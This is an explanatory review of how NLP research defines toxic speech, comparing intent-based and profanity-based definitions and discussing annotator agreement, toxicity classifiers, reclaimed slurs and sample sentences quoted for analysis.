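# Definitions of Toxic Speech in NLP Research: Intent, Profanity, Implicit Prejudice and What Each One Filters Out

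## What a definition of toxic speech does in language technology

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, call text toxic when they judge it harmful or unwelcome. The label covers insults, threats, obscenity and hate speech, which attacks or demeans people because of a protected trait such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Websites use programs that detect toxic language to moderate comments, and developers of language models use them to filter training text and check what the models write. Researchers disagree, though, about what makes a text toxic. Some go by whether the speaker means harm, others by swearwords, the effect on readers or prejudice in the message, so a text that is toxic by one definition may be harmless by another.

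Toxicity detection began as a tool for moderating online comments. The earliest example in *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2020) is a 1997 paper on "flaming", and later researchers studied much the same problem as cyberbullying, harassment, hate speech or toxicity. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) reviewed datasets published between 2016 and 2019 and found that their creators mostly wanted to protect the people under attack, remove illegal content or stop abuse from driving users away. Developers then applied the same tools to pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns, and to the models' own output. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counted 223 papers that used Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service that Google's subsidiary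 Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. Of these papers, 83 used it as a baseline for comparison with other detectors, 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. The last two groups, about two-fifths of the total, used it in building or testing a model.

### From a definition to a decision

A written definition has no effect until somebody applies it, and its meaning can shift in the process. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes each step of one such process. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make the reader leave the discussion. Annotators, the people who label example texts, marked 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages as toxic or non-toxic. A classifier,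 a program that assigns a label or score to a text, learned from these labels to score new comments. The researchers chose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic, to turn the scores into yes-or-no decisions.

The effect of a toxicity score depends on who uses it. Dixon and colleagues compare a website that deletes every comment above the threshold with one whose moderators review high-scoring comments first and then publish them. The first site would delete a harmless comment with a high score, while the second would publish it sooner than lower-scoring comments. A developer who filters pretraining data removes high-scoring text before training, so the model never learns from it. Someone evaluating a finished model runs the classifier on the model's output and uses the scores to report how toxic it appears.

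Vidgen and Derczynski observe that turning a concept of abuse into rules for annotators always involves shortcuts and simplifications. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) showed how much the rules matter in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and the third answered the same question with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.78 with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for personal opinions and 0.15 with the short definition.

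The short definition did no better than no definition. This was one small experiment on hate speech, but the result may also be relevant to Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which is a single sentence too. Longer rules help, but they don't settle every case. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that even in criminal law, experts may disagree about what counts as hate speech.

When the rules don't settle a case, annotators seem to rely on their own outlook. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, deliberately without imposing a definition. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51).

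The rules given to annotators may also differ from the published definition. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's labelling scheme let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, whereas the published definition requires both.

Several annotators usually label each text, and their votes have to be combined into one label. Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi cite datasets that use the majority vote and another that counts a statement as hate speech if a single annotator called it hateful. A comment that one annotator in four calls hateful is therefore labelled hateful under the second rule but not under the first, even though the definition and the votes are the same.

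A classifier learns whatever patterns the labels contain, including some that have nothing to do with the definition. In the Wikipedia data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the classifier came to associate the word itself with toxicity. Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem without changing the definition. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, as further non-toxic examples, and overall performance barely changed.

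A word list flags any text that contains a banned word, so it needs no annotators or training. Vidgen and Derczynski accept that such lists are effective at finding single objectionable words, but they add that people also use "dirty" words for emphasis or as ordinary slang, without malice.

The newest substitute is a large language model that receives the definition as part of its instructions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from news sites, using the same question and definitions that crowd raters had been given. The raters' votes made 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22%. Part of the difference was associated with the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. It flagged "I recommend you also read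 this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Evidently, two labellers can apply the same definition differently.

**Thresholds.** Yue and Vance also used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to estimate the probability that each comment was toxic. With the same definition and model, 57.0% of the comments counted as toxic at a threshold of one half, and 7.6% when they set the threshold to match the share the crowd had flagged. Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers often picked a threshold for Perspective ad hoc, such as 0.7, and did not always report it. The meaning of the scores could not have guided the choice, because a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object or that the text is severe to any particular degree.

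### Over-flagging and under-flagging

Over-flagging means marking text as toxic when the chosen definition does not cover it, and under-flagging means missing text that it does cover. Neither term means anything until someone has chosen a definition, as a small invented count shows.

Suppose a site has 100 comments. Six contain swearwords but no hostility. Four use a swearword to insult someone, and their writers mean to hurt. Five make a prejudiced claim about a group without swearing, and their writers intend no harm. The other 85 have none of these features. A word list flags the ten comments with swearwords.

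| Definition of toxic | Toxic comments | Over-flagged | Under-flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains profanity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Author means harm | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Author means harm, or message is prejudiced | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The list flags the same ten comments in every row, but it makes no errors by the first definition, six by the second and eleven by the third. Published error rates also depend on the definition used as the standard. Yue and Vance call Haiku's extra flags false positives because they count a comment as toxic only if at least half of its crowd raters said so. If one vote were enough, some of those flags could be correct.

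Some flags are errors under any of these definitions. The recommendation of an awesome article, for example, is not hostile, profane, off-putting or prejudiced on any ordinary reading. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of work on toxicity among software developers, warns that broad definitions risk flagging benign language while narrow ones may miss implicit toxicity. This is fair practical advice, but following it requires a separate standard for what is benign, which is usually the point in dispute.

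### Grounds of judgement and manner of expression

Four definitions recur in the literature, often in mixtures.

- Under an intent-based definition, text is toxic only if its author means to insult, threaten, demean or harm.
- Under a profanity definition, text is toxic if it contains words that are socially taboo in themselves, such as swearwords, whether or not they have a target.
- Under a reader-effect definition, text is toxic if it would offend the people who read it or drive them away.
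- Under a definition based on implied prejudice, text is toxic if its message demeans a group, however politely the author puts it.

Toxicity can be judged by the author's intent, the profanity in a text or the text's effect on readers. The distinction between explicit and implicit toxicity instead concerns how the toxicity is expressed. Explicit toxicity is visible in the words themselves, as in insults, threats and slurs (words that derogate a group). Implicit toxicity lies in what a text implies, such as a stereotype stated without any offensive words.

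*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) classifies abuse by whether it is explicit or implicit and, separately, by whether it targets an individual or a group. Implicit abuse therefore need not involve prejudice against a group. One of the paper's examples is a sarcastic comment praising a beauty contestant's "breathtaking" intelligence after a poor answer. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) merges the classification schemes of 18 datasets and also separates directness from target, intensity and theme.

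A definition can combine answers to both questions, since they are separate. The instructions in *ToxiFrench* (2025), a French-language benchmark, make toxicity depend on the author's intent and the intensity of the remark. Under them, a message without insults or vulgarity can be toxic if it implies a hostile judgement, and a vulgar one can be non-toxic. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which tests language models as evaluators, uses a policy that lists coded language and seemingly neutral statements among the forms of toxicity and requires the model to weigh both intent and likely effect. *Combating Toxic Language* describes a rubric for programmers' conversations that counts curse words as toxic but does not count it as toxic when people call their own work "dumb", because they mean no malice.

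Mixtures like these are sensible enough as policy, but they make results harder to interpret, because readers can no longer tell which ground led to a "toxic" label, and published datasets already label similar messages in contradictory ways.

### Seven test sentences

Seven short texts make it possible to compare the definitions on the same material.

- **A.** "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt."
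- **B.** "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference."
- **C.** "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again."
- **D.** "I am a gay man."
- **E.** A reclaimed slur, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, in a warm greeting from one member to another. The word itself does not matter here.
- **F.** "You are a worthless idiot."
- **G.** Sentence F again, this time in a post whose author quotes it in order to condemn it.

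A and B come from Sap and colleagues, who chose 15 posts that each have exactly one feature of interest. A has a swearword but no anti-Black content, and B has anti-Black content but no swearword. C comes from *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to separate the literal sense of a threat from the figurative one. D is an example from Dixon and colleagues and contains one of the identity words that were over-represented in the toxic part of their data. E, F and G were added for this comparison. F is an insult with no swearword and no reference to a group.

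Unlike the rest, E and G cannot be judged from the offending words alone. Judging E requires knowing who is speaking to whom, and judging G requires reading the words around the quotation. Annotators often lack this information. For example, the crowd workers who rated the news comments that Yue and Vance used saw each comment without the one it answered.

Giving annotators context changes some labels, though not always in the same direction. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) recounts two experiments. In one, annotators labelled 250 Wikipedia comments with and without the page title and the preceding comment; 5% of the labels changed, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In the other, annotators who could see the whole preceding thread labelled 10% of 8,000 tweets abusive, compared with 18% without the thread.

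## Toxicity defined by what the speaker intends

Under an intent-based definition, toxicity depends on whether the author means to be hostile, regardless of how crude the words are or how much they upset readers. The definition also assumes that the text somehow expresses that hostility, since a "Good morning" message doesn't become toxic just because the sender privately hoped to annoy a colleague.

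### Three meanings of intent

Taken literally, intent is the writer's actual state of mind. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, which reviews research on online abuse, treats an intention as a combination of a belief, a desire and a sense of value. On this reading, sentence F ("You are a worthless idiot") is toxic if the writer wanted to hurt the recipient, so identical posts by two people could deserve different labels. Only the writer has direct access to this intent, and may lie about it or be unsure of it.

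Intent can also mean what a reasonable reader would infer. The same review notes that lawyers often work this way, for example by treating a signature as an outward sign that someone intends to enter a contract. This gives a moderator something to judge by, but somebody has to decide how much the reasonable reader knows. Most strangers would take sentence C, the threat to kill someone over the dishes, as a joke, but a reader who knew that the writer had attacked that person before might not.

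A third possibility is to look at the speech act, which is what a person does by saying something, such as insulting, threatening, quoting or joking. A man who threatens his neighbour has made a threat even if he does not plan to carry it out. A woman who copies an insult into a complaint to the moderators is quoting it, not insulting anyone. But speech acts can overlap. Many jokes are also insults, so an annotator who labels a post as a joke must still decide whether it is toxic.

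An unprovoked insult gets the same label under all of these readings. Researchers and platforms rarely say which one they mean. Annotators cannot examine anyone's state of mind, so they infer intent or identify the speech act from the text and whatever context they have.

### Hate speech and merely offensive language

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) gives an early definition of hate speech based partly on intent. It covers language that expresses hatred of a particular group, or that is "intended to be derogatory, to humiliate, or to insult" its members. Language that expresses hatred therefore counts even if nobody can show that the speaker also intended to insult.

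The researchers wanted to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive, which they thought earlier researchers had often lumped together with it. Their examples of offensive language were African Americans using a form of the anti-Black slur in everyday conversation, people quoting rap lyrics, and teenagers using homophobic slurs while playing video games. The last example is debatable, since a player who shouts a slur at an opponent may well mean to insult him, though perhaps not gay people in general. The researchers worried that a system that ignores the distinction would label many people as hate speakers, a serious matter in countries where hate speech is a crime.

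Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers gave them the definition and told them to consider context and not to treat any single word as proof of hate. Of the 24,802 tweets with a majority label, 5% were labelled hate speech, 76% offensive and 16.6% neither. Workers unanimously labelled only 1.3% as hate speech. Because the sample included only tweets with listed terms, these shares are a poor guide to Twitter as a whole, but they show that most tweets found with the list were not judged to be hate speech.

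The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the labels. It found 61% of the hateful tweets (a recall of 0.61), and 44% of the tweets it labelled hateful actually were (a precision of 0.44). It misclassified about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by roughly fifteen to one, so even this small error rate produced many false alarms.

The 2017 classifier tended to mistake offensive tweets for hate speech when they contained several slurs, and it missed hateful tweets that contained none, such as one that denied anyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants the right to live in the United States. Some of the mistakes appear to have been made by the workers who labelled the tweets. They were told to consider intent and context, but they seem to have judged partly by the words. They seem to have labelled a tweet as hateful when it called for a boycott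 of the "redskins" team name, which the tweet's author considered racist. They also tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive, a distinction that the definition does not make.

### Why slurs favour an intent-based definition

Slurs are probably the best argument for considering intent, because people use the same word for very different purposes. In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) sorted 39,811 Reddit comments into four main categories, divided into twelve subcategories. Each comment contained one of three slurs (one homophobic, one anti-Black and one transphobic).

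| Use of the word | What it covers | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Conveys contempt for a person or group, including the writer | 20,531 |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | Quotes, discusses or objects to the slur, recalls hearing it, or uses it sarcastically | 16,729 |
| Homonym | Has an unrelated meaning, such as a car's transmission | 1,998 |
| Reclaimed | Members of the group use it for their own, non-derogatory purpose | 553 |

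A word list would flag every comment in Kurrek and colleagues' Reddit dataset, and 48% of the flags would be wrong if only derogatory uses counted as toxic. The share of wrong flags may be quite different across Reddit as a whole, because the dataset deliberately includes forums that support the targeted groups. When Kurrek and colleagues ran Perspective API on 100 random comments from each category, reclaimed slurs and quotation or discussion of slurs scored about as high as derogatory use. A comment telling another user that a word was a slur scored 0.953, and one in which the writer remembered a stranger calling them slurs scored 0.889.

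Annotators can apply the categories without knowing what the author was thinking. Kurrek and colleagues define derogatory use as use that people understand to convey contempt, so the test is what a reasonable reader would infer. They build on the philosopher Christopher Hom, who holds that slurs are offensive whatever the speaker intends or believes, although people can reclaim them or use them for other purposes. The study therefore supports distinguishing between uses of a word more than it supports trying to determine the author's intent.

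Even inferring the speaker's intent proved difficult. Two annotators labeled each comment, and they disagreed on 9% of the comments whose final label was derogatory but on 68% of those whose final label was reclaimed. Kurrek and colleagues also rechecked 100 comments labeled derogatory from a forum where transgender people parody the hostility they meet. After seeing the discussion and the users' histories, they changed 44 of the labels. Parody is unusually hard to label, so the error rate is presumably lower elsewhere.

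### Tests with reclaimed slurs

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues tested how much the author's identity matters by varying it while keeping the words of a post fixed. They took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, selected those that seemed to use a slur without hostility, and replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates. They then filled the blanks with eight LGBTQ+ slurs in turn. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting posts would be harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and if the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if written by a member of the group and 82.4% if written by an outsider.

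The definition the annotators received accounts for part of this gap. It lists nine ways an outsider's post can be harmful, including using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority. Only two grounds apply to everybody: causing a reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system. The percentages therefore measure how much a rule based on identity changes the verdicts, not how much weight the annotators would have given identity on their own.

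The speaker's identity is also only a rough guide to intent. When annotators found a group member's post harmful, the writer was often applying the slur to someone else. Annotators were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted or discussed a slur, remembered hearing it, or spoke up against it.

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and the open-source Detoxify, and three language models on the posts. For posts by group members, GPT-3.5 found 97% of the harmful ones, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. That precision rose to 31% when the researchers told it that the author was a group member and showed it four worked examples. On the 464 posts whose wording made the author's membership clear, with phrases such as "some of us", no model scored above 0.24 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The results look worse than they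 would on ordinary posts because harmful posts were rare among these 464 posts, which makes high precision hard to reach, and because the researchers had picked the original tweets partly for their high Detoxify toxicity ratings.

The choice of slur to fill the blank explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when the prompt gave no information about the author.

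EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, included a competition on detecting reclaimed slurs in 2026, and *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes one of the entries. The most informative recent results for a definition based on intent concern disagreement among people. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about 300 posts containing an anti-Black, a homophobic or a misogynistic slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement on whether a use was derogatory ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement on whether and how the slur was reclaimed ranged from 0.05 to 0.18.

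Dorn's annotators had agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.80 for posts by group members. The two studies used different posts and questions, so the comparison is loose, but the instructions may explain part of the difference. Dorn's annotators had a long list of criteria, while Chance and colleagues deliberately provided no training. Röttger and colleagues also found, in their experiment with the 200 Twitter posts, that detailed rules increase agreement.

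Chance and colleagues also asked annotators whether a moderation system should report each post if its author was a member of the targeted group, and then if the author was an outsider. For the anti-Black slur, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who said yes by an average of 0.42 if the author was a member and 0.14 if the author was an outsider. A Black user of the reclaimed word would therefore often have received a score that annotators thought suitable for an outsider. The two differences were nearly equal for the homophobic slur, while for the misogynistic slur the difference was slightly larger if the author was an outsider.

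In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four newer general-purpose language models and four newer moderation systems on the same 300 posts. Agreement with the annotators' majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa. WildGuard, a moderation model designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been correct for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than that, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

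Adding these definitions improved four of the systems and made two worse. For Google's ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language was allowed. Its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more lenient without becoming much better at telling them apart.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in the prompt cannot supply the contextual judgement that reclaimed slurs require. They may be right, but two problems weaken their evidence. First, the annotators barely agreed about which uses were reclaimed, and for the anti-Black slur their agreement was no better than random. No system could reliably match a majority vote based on such labels, so the especially poor results for that slur may be partly due to the labels. Second, the models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, are well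 behind the best ones available in late 2026. Their results provide little evidence of how a current frontier model would do, particularly if it could read the whole conversation.

### Objections to relying on intent

The tests with slurs point to the main practical objection to this definition, which is that the text gives evidence of intent, but the deciding facts are often who is speaking, to whom, and what happened between them before. Courts regularly judge intent, but they can call witnesses and spend months on a single statement. Moderators have far less time, and classifiers usually have only the text.

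Speech can also cause harm without hostile intent. Someone who repeats a slur thinking it is an ordinary word may still distress the people it refers to, and on Hom's view the word remains offensive. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* acknowledges that some approaches look at observable harm instead, and does not argue that intent is always the better criterion. A defender of intent could reply that such a post is a mistake that calls for an explanation, and that people should reserve "toxic" for hostility. This seems reasonable for deciding whether to punish the writer, but it is less persuasive for deciding whether the post should stay up, because the effect on readers is the same whatever the writer intended.

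Hostile speakers can deny their intent by saying that they were joking, asking a question or stating a preference. If the definition depends strictly on their state of mind, a moderator has little basis for rebutting them. Coded or politely worded prejudice is even easier to deny. Moderators can limit this problem by judging what a reasonable reader would infer, but they will then sometimes condemn people who meant no harm.

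### Intent in datasets and platform rules

Many datasets mention intent in their definitions or annotation instructions without giving annotators the means to judge it. Of the 42 datasets examined in the review of research on online abuse, 20 mentioned intent, 15 gave annotators some context, and 14 required them to identify the target of the abuse. Only three did all of these. The full table in *Summary of datasets appendix* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) shows that 12 of the 20 datasets that mentioned intent provided no context. One of these is Davidson and colleagues' dataset, whose annotators had instructions to consider the context of each tweet but saw only the tweet.

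Detection systems have a similar gap. The same review counted how many of 168 papers on abuse detection algorithms used information outside the text that might help infer intent. The most common kind, data about the user, appeared in 16 of them.

Platforms still write intent into their rules. The review quotes policies as they stood in May 2024, and some of the wording has since changed. As of late November 2026, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads allowed users to quote hateful speech to condemn it, and to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, "where the speaker's intention is clear". In December 2024, Meta still required people "to clearly indicate their intent". The newer text no longer phrases this as a requirement, but Meta may still remove a post if the intention is unclear.

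Intent is only part of Meta's test. The company defines slurs by their effect, as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", and uses intent to decide on exceptions. It also prohibits swearing at a protected group "with intent to insult".

X's *Violent and hateful entities policy* (2023) defines hateful entities as those that have "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct, and this wording was unchanged as of July 2026. TikTok's May 2024 description of hate speech covered content that "intends to or does attack" people over protected attributes, so an actual attack would have counted even if it was unintentional.

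Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs has not always worked. The Oversight Board reviews the company's moderation decisions, and its *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts from 2025 that Meta removed in error and restored after the Board raised them. One was a podcast clip in which a Greek drag queen used a homophobic slur to describe themselves, and another was an affectionate comment to a friend in Ecuador. The Board issues this kind of summary decision only when Meta has reversed itself, so the five cases do not show how often such mistakes occur. When Meta reviewed the Ecuadorian comment again, its evidence of intent was that people there often use the word endearingly. Meta was inferring the writer's intent from local custom, without knowing what the writer was thinking.

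### Proposed remedies and their costs

Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheet codebook for dataset annotation appendix*, list questions for dataset creators. Wang and colleagues want annotators to see the conversation, relevant facts about the users, and the norms of the platform. Annotators would record whether abusive language is present, whether there is identifiable intent behind it, and who the initiators and targets are. The creators would report how well annotators agreed and examine the items that caused disagreement. Because abusive language and intent would be recorded separately, later users of the data who prefer another definition could still use the labels.

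For detection, *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* recommends models that can look up past interactions and the platform's own policy before they label a post. It also suggests that moderators use reports from the community, and that platforms sometimes ask people about their purpose before they share something. The answer would be evidence of intent, although a hostile user can give a harmless one.

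The researchers acknowledge several drawbacks. Annotators may interpret extra context differently and so agree less, although too little context also causes some disagreement. Providing more context also reduces users' privacy, makes annotators' work more tiring, and is harder to do for millions of posts. Organised groups can abuse user reports, and companies that profit from effortless sharing have little reason to slow people down with questions.

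As a narrower solution, X sometimes acts only after a report from the target or an authorised representative, because friendly banter can look offensive to bystanders, according to its *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy*. This makes good use of what the target knows about the relationship, but it would not help much when the target is a whole group or is afraid to complain.

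### The seven sentences judged by intent

The table applies the definition to the seven test sentences. Each verdict is based on the most likely circumstances, and the last column gives a fact outside the quoted words that could reverse it.

| Sentence | Likely speech act | Verdict | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mosquito bites | Complaint | Not toxic | Nothing realistic |
| B. Black doctors | Statement of a preference | Unclear | Depends on whether the writer means to demean |
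| C. Threat over the dishes | Joking complaint | Not toxic | A history of violence |
| D. "I am a gay man" | Self-description | Not toxic | Nothing realistic |
| E. Reclaimed slur | Friendly greeting | Not toxic | The writer is a hostile outsider |
| F. "You are a worthless idiot" | Insult | Toxic | The two are friends who tease each other |
| G. F quoted to condemn it | Quotation | Not toxic | The writer in fact agrees with the insult |

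A and D are easy. A swearword without a target shows no wish to hurt anyone, and neither does a statement about oneself.

The different meanings of intent matter most for sentence B. If the writer sincerely believes that this is a harmless preference, a test of the writer's actual state of mind makes the sentence non-toxic, even though it is prejudiced. A reasonable reader might infer contempt for Black doctors or might accept the disclaimer. Calling the sentence a statement of preference doesn't settle the matter, since people can demean others by stating a preference. The writer's other posts could help, but they might also show that the writer holds the prejudice without any wish to hurt.

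Judging C and F, like E, requires knowing the relationship between the people involved, while the rest of the post is enough to judge G. But a classifier that receives only the quoted sentence has the same input for F and G, so it must give both the same score and will get one of them wrong at any threshold.

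## Toxicity defined by profanity

In its pure form, a profanity definition counts a text as toxic if it contains at least one word from a list, *L*, regardless of who wrote it or why. A thank-you note that contains a listed swearword is therefore toxic, but a death threat is not unless it also contains one.

A word list flags any text that contains a listed word, even if the word appears in a joke, an apology or a quotation. It also flags long documents far more often than short comments, even if people swear at the same rate in both. If one word in a thousand is on the list and the listed words occur independently of each other, a 100-word comment has about a 10% chance of containing one, while a 5,000-word document has about a 99% chance.

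### Choosing the list

Several researchers have started from noswearing.com, an online dictionary of swearwords. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?*, a study of swearing on Twitter, count 349 entries, covering general vulgarities, slurs and sexual terms. They removed two entries as too ambiguous, including one that people mostly typed as a short form of "how". Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018), in *Why Swear?*, removed 82 entries, including anatomical words and the words "gay", "queer" and "lesbian". They also had to write patterns to catch spellings such as "fuuuuck" and "a$$". Some ambiguous words remained, such as "cracker", which can be an insult for white people but had an innocent meaning in 97.5% of its uses in their data.

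Whether *L* should include words for groups of people is a separate decision. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) divides the words that tend to trigger toxicity classifiers into neutral identity words such as "Muslim", group words that may be offensive (mostly slurs, including reclaimed ones), and swearwords that don't refer to a group. A profanity definition strictly requires only the swearwords, but in practice the lists usually contain slurs too, so *L* includes both here. It excludes identity words and mild insults such as "idiot".

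Some datasets come close to this definition even though people labelled them. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) interpret Davidson and colleagues' "offensive" category as covering any text with profanity or similar terms, harmful or not. Pamungkas and colleagues make a similar point about OLID, a widely used dataset of offensive tweets, in which profanity alone can make a tweet offensive. But the annotators did not apply this rule strictly. Of the 1,320 OLID tweets that contained a word from the edited noswearing.com list, they labelled 209 "not offensive". They also labelled 3,289 tweets "offensive" that contained no listed word, so OLID's definition covers much more than swearing.

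### Advantages of a word list

A word list is easy to build and takes little computation to run. A short one may be enough, since a study cited by Pamungkas and colleagues found that seven words made up about 90% of the swearing in a sample of tweets. Anyone can read the list, see which word caused a flag and argue for removing it. The results are repeatable as long as nobody edits the list. By contrast, Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a log of the changes, so the same comment could receive different scores at different times. A word list also avoids the main practical difficulty with an intent-based definition, which was having to guess what the writer was thinking.

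The definition is right for some purposes. The maker of a children's game may want no swearing at all, and so may a company choosing which pages to advertise on, whether or not they believe that a swearword about mosquito bites harms anyone. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* notes that some websites may need to detect threats but not profanity, while others may need the opposite. The definition causes problems when people treat a profanity filter's output as a measure of hostility or harm.

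### The learned form

A classifier can end up applying something close to a profanity definition even if nobody chose one. One example is Detoxify, a set of open-source classifiers that the content-moderation company Unitary released in 2020. According to the documentation for one of them, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a comment with words associated with swearing, insults or profanity will probably be classified as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", for example when it is humorous or self-deprecating.

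A single word can determine whether a classifier scores a sentence as toxic. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports a toxicity score of 99.70% for "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" and 0.05% for the same sentence without "stupid". Few people would call "stupid" a swearword, so the classifier has in effect learned a longer list than *L*, one that nobody can read or edit.

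A swearword is nearly sufficient for a high toxicity score from Detoxify, but it is not necessary. "Women are not as smart as men" scores 91.41%, although it contains no swearword or insult.

The people who labelled the training data used a version of Jigsaw's definition, which is based on a comment's effect on readers rather than on profanity. Comments with swearwords presumably met this definition often enough that the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as strong evidence of toxicity. Detoxify users may therefore believe they are applying a reader-effect definition when, for comments with swearwords, they are mostly applying a profanity definition.

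### What people use swearwords for

The distinction between profanity and abuse matters because people don't swear mainly to attack each other. Linguists and psychologists have long observed that people also swear for emphasis, in pain, as a joke or to show that they belong to a group. Pamungkas and colleagues cite research finding that swearing among friends strengthened social bonds and that swearing increased people's tolerance of pain.

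Holgate and colleagues measured how common some of these uses are. Seven crowd workers classified the function of each of the 8,524 vulgar words in 7,800 tweets by Americans who had filled in a survey about themselves. Agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51). The researchers left out swearing as an immediate reaction to physical pain, which they expected to be rare in writing and hard to recognise.

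| Function of the word | Share of uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | 29.8% | "today is a good ass day" |
| Expressing emotion | 24.8% | "a pain in the ass" |
| Manner of speaking | 17.0% | "save my ass on these exams" |
| Aggression | 15.2% | "You are an ass" |
| Not vulgar in context | 8.2% | The film title *Kick Ass 2* |
| Signalling group identity | 4.7% | "Now this is a group of ass kickers!" |

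If only aggressive uses count as toxic, about 85% of the words that a list would flag in these tweets are false alarms. A moderator who cares about aggression could reduce the false alarms by dropping "hell", which was aggressive in only 1% of its uses, and "shit" (5%), while keeping "asshole" (86%). No list can deal well with words such as "fuck" (29%) and "bitch" (58%), which are often used as attacks and often not.

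Pamungkas and colleagues labeled 1,511 uses of swearwords in the OLID tweets. They counted a use as abusive if the tweet's author meant it to insult or abuse a person or group, and marked 620 (41%) as abusive and 891 as not abusive. The two annotators who judged each word agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, though they were the researchers themselves and spoke English as a second language. They disagreed mostly about tweets that were very short or required outside knowledge.

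The 41% is much higher than Holgate's 15%. The two studies defined the hostile category a little differently, but the source of the tweets probably matters more. Holgate's tweets came from the timelines of ordinary survey participants, whereas OLID's were collected in a deliberate search for offensive language. A word list's error rate therefore depends heavily on where it is used, and the list may look much better on a research dataset than on everyday conversation.

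The particular swearword gives a little information about whether a use is abusive. In Pamungkas and colleagues' data, always guessing "not abusive" would have been right for 59% of the words, and a simple classifier given only the swearword was right for about 68%. BERT, a stronger language model that was given the whole tweet, found 69% of the abusive uses in a test sample, and 61% of the words it marked as abusive were abusive.

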